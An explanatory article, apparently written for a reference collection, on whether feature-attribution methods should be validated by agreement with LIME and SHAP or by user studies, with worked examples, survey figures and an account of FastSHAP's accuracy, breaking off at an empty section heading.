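# Validating feature-attribution explanations: user studies or agreement with LIME and SHAP

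## How LIME and SHAP work, and what it means to validate an explanation

A feature-attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Researchers who propose a new method often defend it by showing that its scores are close to those of LIME or SHAP. Critics reply that explanations are for people, and that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation is good. LIME and SHAP can give different scores even when both are applied correctly, so understanding the dispute requires knowing what each one computes.

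Suppose a bank refuses loans to anyone with less than a 70 percent chance of repaying. Its model gives the average applicant 80 percent but gives one applicant 55, so that applicant is refused. An attribution divides the 25-point difference among the facts on the form: minus 20 for two missed card payments, minus 12 for existing debt, and plus 7 for a long spell in the same job. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan application as their example of a local explanation, which gives the reasons for a specific decision rather than the general patterns in a model. The scores describe the model, not the world, so the minus 12 does not mean that paying off the debt would make this applicant a safer borrower. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attributions become causal claims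 only under assumptions that researchers seldom state.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with a figure showing a doctor and a flu diagnosis. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME is based on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave almost like a simple weighted sum near one input. It uses only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so it works on any kind of model.

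LIME first rewrites the input as yes/no features that a person can read. For a text, each feature is a word, present or absent. For an image, each feature is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, shown or greyed out. For tabular data such as a loan form, "absent" means replacing the applicant's value with one drawn from a suitable distribution or with a fixed reference value, as *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes.

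1. Perturb the input: switch off a random selection of features, and repeat this until there are several thousand altered copies.
2. Query the model: run it on every copy and record the output.
3. Weight the copies by closeness, so that those resembling the original count for more.
4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted copies. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the original input, $z$ for an altered copy, $z'$ for that copy as a row of ones and zeros, and $g$ for the linear model. LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

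$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weights fall off. There is also a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most $K$ features to have a non-zero coefficient: a Lasso regression, which drives weak coefficients to zero, picks the $K$ features, and ordinary least squares then sets their weights. The standard software departs from this recipe. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), its default is ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients somewhat, and a preset kernel width.

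The kernel's width matters a good deal. With a very wide kernel, the linear model has to summarise the behaviour of $f$ everywhere at once. With a very narrow one, *Explaining the Explainer* finds that in the tabular version of LIME almost all the weight goes to copies whose values are in the same bins as the original's, and the fit becomes an uninformative constant. Ribeiro and colleagues concede two further limits. Image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since every patch is sepia. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear summary; they suggest measuring how well the fit matches the samples and reporting this to the user.

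Each explanation also requires running the model thousands of times. In 2016, using 5,000 samples to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from an image classifier took about ten minutes. Much of the demand for faster substitutes comes from this computing time.

### SHAP

SHAP is based on cooperative game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally and depend on one another. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings.

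The calculation needs a value function, written $v(S)$: a rule for what the model outputs when only the features in a set $S$ are known and the rest count as absent. With $d$ features in all, forming the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are added one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding feature $i$, taken over all possible orders.

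Lundberg and Lee justify these values with a theorem. Among all attributions that add up feature scores in this way, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) restate in *Explainable AI for Trees*. Local accuracy means that the scores sum to the difference between the baseline and the prediction, as with the 25 points in the loan example. Missingness means that a feature that never changes the value function gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, its score must not fall.

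The theorem fixes the scores only after someone has chosen the value function, which must specify how to fill in missing features, since most models cannot run without them. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe three common ways to do this: use a fixed baseline value, average the output over values from the whole dataset (the marginal distribution), or average it over values that fit the features still known (the conditional distribution). Suppose the missing feature is the income of an applicant with a large mortgage. The marginal rule tries every income in the dataset, including some too low for any bank to have granted that mortgage, whereas the conditional rule uses the incomes of people with mortgages of similar size. The two rules give the same Shapley values in general only if the features are independent of each other.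 Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional rule but usually assume independence to make it computable, which is one reason several different quantities are now called SHAP.

Cost is the other difficulty. The number of subsets doubles with each feature, and 30 features already have more than a billion. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, gets round this with a regression of the same form as LIME's. They proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty, keeps the squared error, and gives a copy with $s$ of its $d$ features present the weight

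$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

Unlike LIME's weights, which decline with distance from the original input, these are largest for copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features. With ten features, a copy that lacks one feature has weight 0.1, as does a copy that has only one left, while a copy with five has about 0.0014. The full input and the empty one have infinite weight, so the linear model must match the real one exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb, and that a regression with those weights does not recover Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the subsets, so it returns an estimate. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP computes the values exactly, in time that grows with the number of leaves and the square of the trees' depth instead of exponentially with the number of features.

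### One patient, three sets of scores

Lundberg and Lee illustrated SHAP with a toy "sickness score" for fever and cough. A simpler version shows how attributions can differ. A model returns 10 if a patient has a fever, a cough or both, and 0 otherwise. The patient in this example has both. Treating a symptom as absent means entering "no" for it.

The simplest attribution method removes one symptom at a time and records how far the output drops. If either the fever or the cough is removed, the output stays at 10 because the other symptom is enough to produce it. Both symptoms therefore score 0, although together they are the whole reason for the prediction.

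Shapley values average each symptom's contribution over the two orders in which fever and cough can be added. If fever is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 10 and gets all the credit. If cough is added first, cough gets all the credit, so each symptom averages 5. KernelSHAP gives the same result because its infinite weights require a baseline of 0 and two coefficients that sum to 10, and an even split best fits the two single-symptom cases.

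For LIME, suppose the patient's real record has weight 1, each record with a single symptom has weight 0.5, and the empty record has weight 0.25. Unpenalized least squares then gives each symptom a score of 3.33, with an intercept of 4.44. The fitted line predicts 11.11 for the patient, but the model returns 10, so the scores lack local accuracy.

All three methods use the same four outputs. As Lin and colleagues show for a wider family of methods, each score is a sum of model outputs, and the methods differ in the multipliers. For fever they are:

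| Symptoms entered | Model output | One at a time | Shapley | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 10 | +1 | +1/2 | +2/3 |
| Fever only | 10 | 0 | +1/2 | +1/3 |
| Cough only | 10 | −1 | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| Score for fever | | 0 | 5 | 3.33 |

These figures are exact and involve no sampling, so the differences come entirely from the definitions. If each missing symptom multiplies a record's weight by $r$, the LIME score is $10r/(1+r)$. The example uses $r = 0.5$. When $r = 1$, all records count equally and LIME also gives 5. As $r$ shrinks towards 0, the score falls towards 0, the result of removing symptoms one at a time. An analyst can therefore obtain any score from nearly 0 to 5 by adjusting the kernel width.

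Shapley values also depend on the value function. Suppose that "absent" now means "unknown" instead of "no", and that the patient comes from a ward where half the people have a fever and half have a cough, independently. The model's average output on that ward is 7.5, which leaves only 2.5 points to explain, so the Shapley values drop to 1.25 each. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts attribution methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they analyse and how they summarise the results. Only the summary method changes in the table, whereas the ward example changes only how features are removed. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature-attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who reports scores should report those assumptions too.

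### Four things a validation might show

People who say an explanation method "works" may mean any of four things. Agreement is how closely its scores match those of a reference method, usually LIME or SHAP. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and usefulness is how much seeing it improves their measured performance on a task.

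Agreement is the easiest to measure, but the result depends on which reference is chosen. A new method that produced attributions of 3.33 and 3.33 for the patient would match the LIME fit above exactly, but its attributions would be a third lower than the Shapley values.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard statement of the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because its persuasiveness would mislead the judge. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. They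 list Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper, which compared SHAP scores with the credit that people assigned in toy problems, among the works that blur the two ideas.

Researchers test faithfulness by experimenting on the model, without relying on human opinion. A common test is to erase the highest-scoring features and check that the output changes, or to keep only those features and check that it doesn't. These tests also depend on definitions, as the fever patient shows. Erasing either symptom alone leaves the output at 10, as the scores of 0 and 0 imply, so the Shapley values look exaggerated. Erasing both lowers the output by 10, the sum of the Shapley values, so the zeros look wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, and they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, perhaps for particular tasks or regions of the input, instead of passing or failing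 a method outright.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights would be unrelated to the words the model relied on. An experiment on those users would correctly find the system useful but would not measure its faithfulness. More ordinarily, an explanation is faithful but not useful. Ribeiro and colleagues note that users can't be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight.

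*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) lists twelve properties of a good explanation. Its "correctness" is faithfulness, and its "coherence" is plausibility, meaning agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs. It places comparisons between explanation methods under coherence, next to comparisons with expert knowledge. On that view, a high correlation with SHAP shows that the new scores match what people in the field already expect, but doesn't test whether they are faithful to the model.

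### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. The loan model could be evaluated at all three of their levels.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without involving people. The measure might be the correlation between a new method's scores and SHAP's over a thousand old applications, or the result of an erasure test.

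In human-grounded evaluation, people, usually lay people, do a simplified task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest showing participants two explanations and asking which is better, or asking how the input would have to change for the model to change its output. They also suggest forward simulation, in which participants see an application and its explanation and predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. This measures how well participants understand the model.

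Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the system's intended users doing their real work. For example, loan officers would decide applications with and without the attribution scores, and the experimenters would count the bad decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by other humans. Success at this level is strong evidence because the experiment directly tests what the system is for, but this evidence is also the most expensive kind to collect.

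The levels are supposed to support one another. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a formal measure most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of explanations it stands for. They also accept such measures for immature methods and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. Their general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. Functional evidence is enough for a claim to better optimise an accepted definition of interpretability, but a claim to help loan officers needs testing with loan officers or a close substitute.

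### How rare user studies are

The most quoted figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a professional librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of academic publications and preprints, and found 18,254 papers on explainability. A narrower search for signs of human involvement left 253. Three people read and scored each of those and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included some form of human study, which is 0.7 percent of the original 18,254.

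The count depends on the wording of titles and abstracts. The larger set includes papers that contain "XAI", or a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" right beside "AI" or "machine learning". For the smaller set, a paper also needed a word like "human" or "user" just before one from a short list that includes "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" and "interview". The list omits "study", so an abstract that mentions a "user study" but uses none of the listed phrases does not qualify. As printed, the query would miss the original LIME and SHAP papers, though both report experiments with people. *Explainable AI for Trees* compares its scores with the judgements of 33 people recruited online, but the method would count it as a paper without human evidence, because its title places it among the 18,254 and its abstract lacks the phrases required for the 253.

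Reviewers who look past the abstract find many more user studies. Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020, and 22 percent of them included a user study. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model answer set questions about 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in 11 percent of the papers and claims to have tested faithfulness in 56 percent. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 88 percent. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) searched broadly enough to include papers that never explicitly mention a user study but whose results suggest one. After its first screening, 1,346 papers remained, though these were candidates and not confirmed user studies.

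Suh and colleagues anticipated some of this. They wrote that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7 percent of papers would have tested anything on people. The conference reviews suggest that even 7 percent is too low for papers at the main machine-learning venues. Part of the gap arises because the 18,254 papers include some that use explanations for scientific discovery and make no claim about helping a user. A fair reading is that between a tenth and a fifth of explainability papers at these conferences involve human participants, and that 0.7 percent is a lower bound produced by a strict search.

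Many of the existing user studies provide little evidence. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues reviewed, 13 do not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, which measures plausibility. Only 23 percent of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found had domain experts as participants, or about one in twenty of the papers that introduced a new method.

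## The arguments for agreement and for user studies

Suppose the bank in the loan example replaces SHAP with an amortized explainer, a neural network that learns to output attributions in one pass instead of computing them afresh for each applicant. Its developers report that its scores are close to SHAP's, and they run no experiment with loan officers. To call the new scores good explanations, they need an argument with four premises:

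1. SHAP's scores for this model and this applicant are well defined.
2. The network reproduces those scores closely.
3. SHAP's scores are a valid explanation of the decision.
4. A close copy of a valid explanation is also valid.

If all four are true, the network's scores are valid and a new user study is unnecessary.

### From a good estimator to a good explanation

Shapley values are well defined once someone has chosen the value function. LIME is a less definite target, because its scores change with the kernel width and the random sample. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that nobody has stated which aspect of an explanation LIME's neighbourhood setting is supposed to control. Agreement with LIME therefore means agreement at one particular setting.

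A definite target and a small error are enough to show that the network is a good estimator. People normally judge a faster algorithm for a known quantity this way. For example, the maker of a finger-prick glucose meter compares its readings with a laboratory's, but doesn't have to run a new trial to show that people with diabetes benefit from knowing their blood sugar, because medical research established that long ago. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes its amortized explainer in the subtitle as "Real-Time Shapley Value Estimation", and the target and the error are enough to support that description.

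*Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection* (2022) treats accuracy and faithfulness as separate research questions. It tests whether a new estimator is more accurate than its rivals by comparing their results with exact Shapley values computed by brute force. It then tests whether the estimator's explanations are more faithful, which would be unnecessary if accuracy guaranteed faithfulness.

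The glucose comparison fails because no long record of trials shows that SHAP's scores are themselves a valid explanation. Lundberg and Lee offer their uniqueness theorem and some experiments in which SHAP matched human intuition better than LIME and DeepLIFT, an older attribution method for neural networks. One of their paper's peer reviewers praised KernelSHAP as a much better way to approximate Shapley values than earlier sampling methods, but called the claim that SHAP values are a superior form of explanation "contentious" and thought the examples had been chosen to favour SHAP.

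The reviewer's counterexample was a filter in an image network that outputs zero unless the image matches some pattern well enough. When the image doesn't match, a person might say that no pixel mattered. SHAP may still give positive scores to the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest, even if the image is white noise. SHAP's match with human intuition therefore depends on the example, though this doesn't make SHAP unfaithful, since those pixels do push the filter towards or away from its threshold.

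"Valid" can also mean different things. The theorem guarantees certain mathematical properties, and a match with intuition is evidence of plausibility, but neither is evidence that SHAP helps a loan officer. Agreement with SHAP can be evidence that a new method helps people only if a user study has already shown that SHAP helps people doing a similar task.

A method's popularity is not much of a substitute for validation either. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen said they had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only ten cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a method can become the standard without anyone establishing that its explanations are valid.

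Whether validity carries over to a close copy depends on what the explanation is for. Write $\phi_i$ for SHAP's scores and $\hat\phi_i$ for the network's. Anyone can use either set to predict the model's output when only some features are present, by adding the scores of those features to the baseline. With the same baseline, the two predictions never differ by more than

$$\sum_i \bigl|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i\bigr|$$

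A faithfulness test based on such predictions will therefore give nearly the same result for both sets if the total error is small.

The effect on people has no such limit. Suppose SHAP gives the refused applicant minus 20 for missed payments and minus 12 for existing debt, while the network gives minus 15 and minus 17. Each score is off by five points and the total is unchanged, but an officer who reads only the top line will tell the applicant that debt was the main reason. If two scores are nearly tied, an error of a fraction of a point can reverse their order.

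### The case for relying on agreement

A defender of agreement can concede all this and still object that a user study is a poor way to evaluate an estimator. If the copy is good, any difference it makes to people will be small, and small differences take large experiments to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in officers' accuracy from 72 to 70 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experimenter would need about 8,000 independent decisions with each set of scores. If a smaller study found no difference, that would be weak evidence that none exists. A team can measure the error against SHAP without any participants, and can do so for every version of the network.

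The cost of user studies is a serious problem when evaluation is part of development. A review published by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, describes a method that favours models whose labels people can predict quickly. The reviewer notes that each evaluation of a model requires a user study. To save money, the method uses these studies only for models that already fit the data well.

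The results also vary with the display and the participants. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports an online survey on explanations of an image classifier that recognised animals. Three methods, ProtoPNet, ACE and RISE, each highlighted parts of the picture. Their different graphical formats confused people in pilot tests, so the student who ran the project redrew all the explanations in one style. The 148 respondents then picked up to two favourites from as many as six explanations of each picture, without knowing which method had produced which. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. Respondents with experience of explanation methods favoured ProtoPNet more strongly, but those without it preferred ACE, so a different mix of respondents could have changed the winner.

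Survey participants also said which parts of each animal they expected to matter. The explanations they preferred correlated with those expectations. For example, ACE's score correlated with expecting an elephant's trunk to matter, and ProtoPNet's with expecting the stripes of tigers and zebras to matter. People would answer this way if they favoured explanations that matched their own idea of the animal, regardless of what the network had relied on.

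A plausible but false explanation can therefore get high ratings. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue for this reason. Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude both human judgements and explanations that people have written as an answer key. Such a key records what the model should have relied on. If the bank's model refused an applicant because of a postcode, and an expert had marked debt as the proper reason, a faithful explanation citing the postcode would score worse than a false one citing debt.

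Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, go further and argue that people's limited insight into a model's internals rules out human judgement altogether. This is a good argument against ratings but a weaker one for agreement. Cai and colleagues also hold that feature attribution has no ground truth that exactly describes a model's behaviour, so they can't treat SHAP's scores as the correct answer. They experiment on the model instead, but such experiments are also disputed. An earlier test called ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the highest-scoring features throughout a dataset, retrains the model and treats a large loss of accuracy as evidence for the explanation. Many popular methods did no better on it than random deletion. Cai and colleagues blame the test, because features with large negative scores survive the deletion and a retrained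 model can learn from them. They propose keeping the top-ranked features and deleting the others.

Some researchers count agreement as a measure of quality. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, compared LIME, SHAP and three other methods on four healthcare datasets, using six metrics. One metric, which they call consistency, is the rank correlation between different methods' top five features. LIME and SHAP agreed more closely than the other pairs tested, though the level of agreement varied across datasets. Qureshi and colleagues state that their study involved no validation by clinicians and doesn't aim to support clinical decisions. Leaving out a user study is defensible within those limits.

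### The case for user studies

Developers usually promise that an explanation will help someone understand a model, catch its mistakes or make a better decision, and each of these is a claim about people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) objects that the main ways of evaluating attribution methods measure only the relationship between the explanation and the model, so it is unclear how well they predict practical usefulness. The paper proposes measuring how well explanations help users learn to predict a classifier's decisions.

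No computed score can show by itself whether an explanation helps the people who use it. Suppose two groups of loan officers receive the same SHAP scores, one as a ranked bar chart and the other as a table of unlabelled decimals. The error, the correlation with SHAP and the result of any erasure test are the same for both groups because the attributions are the same. If the officers with the chart make better decisions, these measures cannot explain the difference. The same holds if both groups see the chart but only one has been trained to read it.

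A faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful either. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual explanation, which lists changes to the input that would have reversed the decision. It may describe the model perfectly and still be useless to a rejected applicant if the change it lists is a different age or race.

The objection about plausible falsehoods is correct, but it applies to ratings and not to every experiment with people. In forward simulation, participants' predictions are scored against the model's own output. An explanation that wrongly attributes a rejection to existing debt may convince everyone who reads it, but participants who then predict that the model would approve the same applicant without the debt will be wrong. In a decision task, participants' decisions might be scored against which borrowers repaid. A participant's opinion of the explanation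 has no direct effect on either score.

People who want more user studies tend to accept this distinction. Moshkovitz and colleagues say studies should measure whether explanations improve task performance, not whether users find them plausible, satisfying or faithful. Stefanowski also wants more evaluation with people, but warns against simple satisfaction questionnaires and recommends running pilot tests and drawing on survey research in psychology.

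People can perform better with an unfaithful explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system showed, so improved performance doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. A successful trial with loan officers would support the claim that the scores help them, but the bank would still need to test the model before telling applicants that the scores reflect the real reasons for refusal.

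### What peer reviewers have asked for

NeurIPS has published the reviews of papers it accepted, and some of those reviews discuss evidence from people. They show what reviewers were willing to accept, but not how often a missing user study leads to rejection.

The clearest complaint concerns *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (2018), which introduced a method based on local linear models and random forests. The method beat LIME on seven of eight datasets on a computed measure the paper called a causal metric. One reviewer wrote that, from a user's point of view, it might be hard to be convinced of the method's interpretability "in this way only", but asked for concrete illustrations rather than an experiment. The other two reviewers did not mention users, and one of them, who recommended a marginal accept, was mainly worried that the datasets were small.

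*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2020) included a user study, and the paper's reviewers disagreed about the study's value. The paper's method, ExpO, trains a model to behave almost linearly near each input, so that linear explanations such as LIME's fit it better. Participants in a housing-price task used explanations to decide what to change to get a favourable outcome, and they did significantly better when the model had been trained with ExpO. One reviewer found this a realistic way to evaluate explanations but would have liked the hypotheses to be registered in advance. Another raised the paper's score after the authors replied, and admitted having given the user study too little credit.

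A less impressed reviewer argued that ExpO's good results on two computed metrics proved little, because the method optimises those metrics directly. The reviewer also found it unsurprising that people did better, and wanted the user study to compare ExpO with other methods. The request is reasonable, but the two criticisms don't fit together well. If people were bound to do better once the metrics improved, the metrics are good evidence. Otherwise, only an experiment with people could have shown whether the improvement was useful.

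Reviewers of *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019) linked the two kinds of evidence more directly. The paper proposed infidelity, a measure of how badly an explanation accounts for changes in a model's output when someone perturbs the input. One reviewer noted that lower infidelity appeared to go with higher accuracy among human participants. Another thought the human evaluations were good validation for the new measures, which would mean that experiments with people can test metrics as well as explanation methods.

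### Testing the metrics on people first

Moshkovitz and colleagues based a general proposal on this in their July 2026 position paper. They would use an automated metric only after checking that it predicts human performance on a specific task, an approach they call task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers would have to test whether stability, sparsity and similar properties matter for a given task. The proposal goes further than Doshi-Velez and Kim's similar advice by tying the validation to a named task and a named group of users.

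At the bank, the task might be spotting applicants whom the model has wrongly refused. Researchers would give loan officers explanations from several methods and record how many wrong refusals they caught with each. They would then check which computed metrics ranked the methods in the same order as the officers' results. They could use any metric that did to screen new methods for that task, but would need to check it again before using it for another task, such as advising applicants on how to qualify.

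Moshkovitz and colleagues call metrics that have never passed such a check a "phantom" category of evaluation, mathematically precise but practically meaningless. They cite their survey, in which 12 of the 34 respondents had used quantitative measures, four had run user studies and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. They infer that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter to their work. The figures are consistent with that, but also with simpler causes, such as a lack of time or convenient software.

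The paper responds to the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. It argues that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, but explanation research has no comparable signal. Without one, more methods would probably add to the confusion. The paper mainly criticizes methods that promise to help stakeholders, and it exempts research on model internals aimed at scientific understanding.

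The proposal would make many user studies unnecessary, but not all. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe validated metrics as a cheaper complement to experiments with people. Their checklist for authors asks them to evaluate with people in the intended setting and accepts a validated metric where that isn't possible.

Researchers could include agreement with SHAP among the metrics they test. If officers reliably did better with methods closer to SHAP, the bank's developers would have evidence that closeness to SHAP makes an explanation useful. But a link established using methods that differ from SHAP for ordinary design reasons might not hold for a network trained specifically to minimise its distance from SHAP, a problem related to the ExpO reviewer's complaint about optimised metrics. Such a network would score well on agreement either way, so the officers would have to try at least one.

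## How closely fast methods reproduce LIME and SHAP

The bank's developers have to show that their network's scores are close to SHAP's. If the model has few features, they can calculate the exact Shapley values and measure the difference. They can't do this for most modern models, so they compare the network's scores with a slower estimate of the Shapley values, and the comparison is only as accurate as that estimate.

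### Why exact values are out of reach

The number of subsets in the Shapley formula doubles with each added feature, because every existing subset can occur with or without the new one. A form with 12 features has 4,096 subsets, which is manageable. A form with 60 has more than a billion billion, and an image divided into 196 patches has about $10^{59}$.

Sampling is one way to avoid evaluating every subset or order of features. KernelSHAP samples subsets, while permutation sampling averages each feature's contribution over randomly selected orders. Each order takes about as many model evaluations as there are features. With either method, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times the computation. The sampling also has to be repeated for every new applicant.

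An amortized explainer does most of its computation during training. Two applicants with nearly identical forms should usually get similar scores, so a network that has learned to explain one can explain the other in a single pass. Training the network directly on exact Shapley values is impractical, because calculating them for thousands of applicants takes too much computation.

### How FastSHAP learns without exact values

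Jethani and colleagues designed FastSHAP around KernelSHAP's regression, in which the Shapley values are the scores that best predict the model's output on weighted subsets. A network can therefore learn them by practising that prediction. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw an input from the training data, a class that the model can predict, and a subset of the features, with KernelSHAP's weights as the odds.
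2. Run the network to get a score for every feature.
3. Correct the scores so that they sum to the difference between the model's full output and its baseline. Any gap goes to all the features in equal shares.
4. Predict the output for the subset by adding its features' scores to the baseline, and square the error of this prediction.
5. Adjust the network slightly to reduce the squared error.

With $v$ as the value function for the chosen class and $\hat\phi_i$ as the corrected scores, the loss for one draw is

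$$\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

In the earlier example of the patient with a fever and a cough, the model returns 10 if either symptom is present and 0 if neither is. If the network gives fever 7 and cough 1, the scores sum to 8 instead of 10, so the correction adds 1 to each, making 8 and 2. For fever alone, the predicted output is 8 and the real one is 10, so the squared error is 4. For cough alone, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 64, so the average is 34. The true Shapley values, 5 and 5, give an average of 25, the lowest possible for two scores that sum to 10. Because even a perfect explainer would have a loss of 25 here, developers can't judge the accuracy of the scores from the training loss and need a separate reference.

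Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction in step 3 never moves the scores, taken together, further from the true values. In the example, the total squared error falls from 20 to 18. An individual score can still get worse, as fever's does when it moves from 7 to 8. On census data, using the correction during and after training reduced the average distance to the reference from 0.050 to 0.023.

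The FastSHAP paper also proves that a network with the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values. The proof requires scores that sum correctly, a large enough dataset, training that finds the best possible network, and a network flexible enough to represent the exact values for every input. A sufficiently large network is flexible enough if the Shapley values vary continuously with the input. The result holds only for inputs that the training distribution covers, so exact values aren't guaranteed for an applicant unlike any in the bank's records. The proof also doesn't show how close a real network gets to the exact values.

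By default, FastSHAP's value function is a surrogate network trained to imitate the original model's average output when some features are hidden. Jethani and colleagues used the same surrogate to calculate the reference values, so their accuracy figures exclude any error in the surrogate.

### FastSHAP against sampling

The main test used three tabular datasets: US census records (12 features), online news articles (60) and company bankruptcies (96). Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP until its values converged and used those values as the reference. They measured FastSHAP's average distance from the reference, then counted how many model evaluations each sampling method needed to get equally close.

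KernelSHAP, the slowest method in the comparison, needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match FastSHAP. Drawing each subset together with its complement reduced this to 250 to 1,000. Permutation sampling needed 300 to 1,000, and a version that draws orders in balanced pairs needed 200 to 500. FastSHAP's advantage is thus at least 600-fold over the original KernelSHAP and 200-fold over the best sampler. On the census data, 4,096 evaluations would have given the exact answer, so KernelSHAP needed more than a quarter of the full calculation to match FastSHAP.

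On a fourth dataset, from a bank's marketing campaign, FastSHAP was tested with three value functions: the surrogate, the marginal rule and a fixed baseline. The samplers needed from 200 to nearly 1,000 evaluations to match FastSHAP with each. FastSHAP can therefore learn whichever set of Shapley values its developers choose, and a small error is no reason to prefer one set to another.

Because the references had converged, these results are good evidence that FastSHAP's estimates are accurate on tabular data. However, the results are average distances between sets of scores, so they don't show how often FastSHAP ranked a different feature first, which a loan officer would notice.

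Jethani and colleagues considered converged Shapley values infeasible to compute for images, so they had no reference to compare against. They tested faithfulness instead, by removing or keeping the highest-scoring regions and recording how often the classifier's prediction stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, FastSHAP scored 0.42 with the top regions removed (lower is better) and 0.78 with only those regions kept (higher is better). KernelSHAP with the same surrogate scored 0.54 and 0.86. Both methods were estimating the same Shapley values, so accurate estimates would have given nearly the same scores. At least one method must have been quite inaccurate, but we can't tell which from this test. Jethani and colleagues also left out the sum correction for images, so one of the conditions of their proof did not hold.

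On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train and then explained 1,000 images in under three seconds. KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain the same 1,000 images, so FastSHAP saves time only when there are more than about 1,500 images to explain.

### Training on cheap, noisy labels

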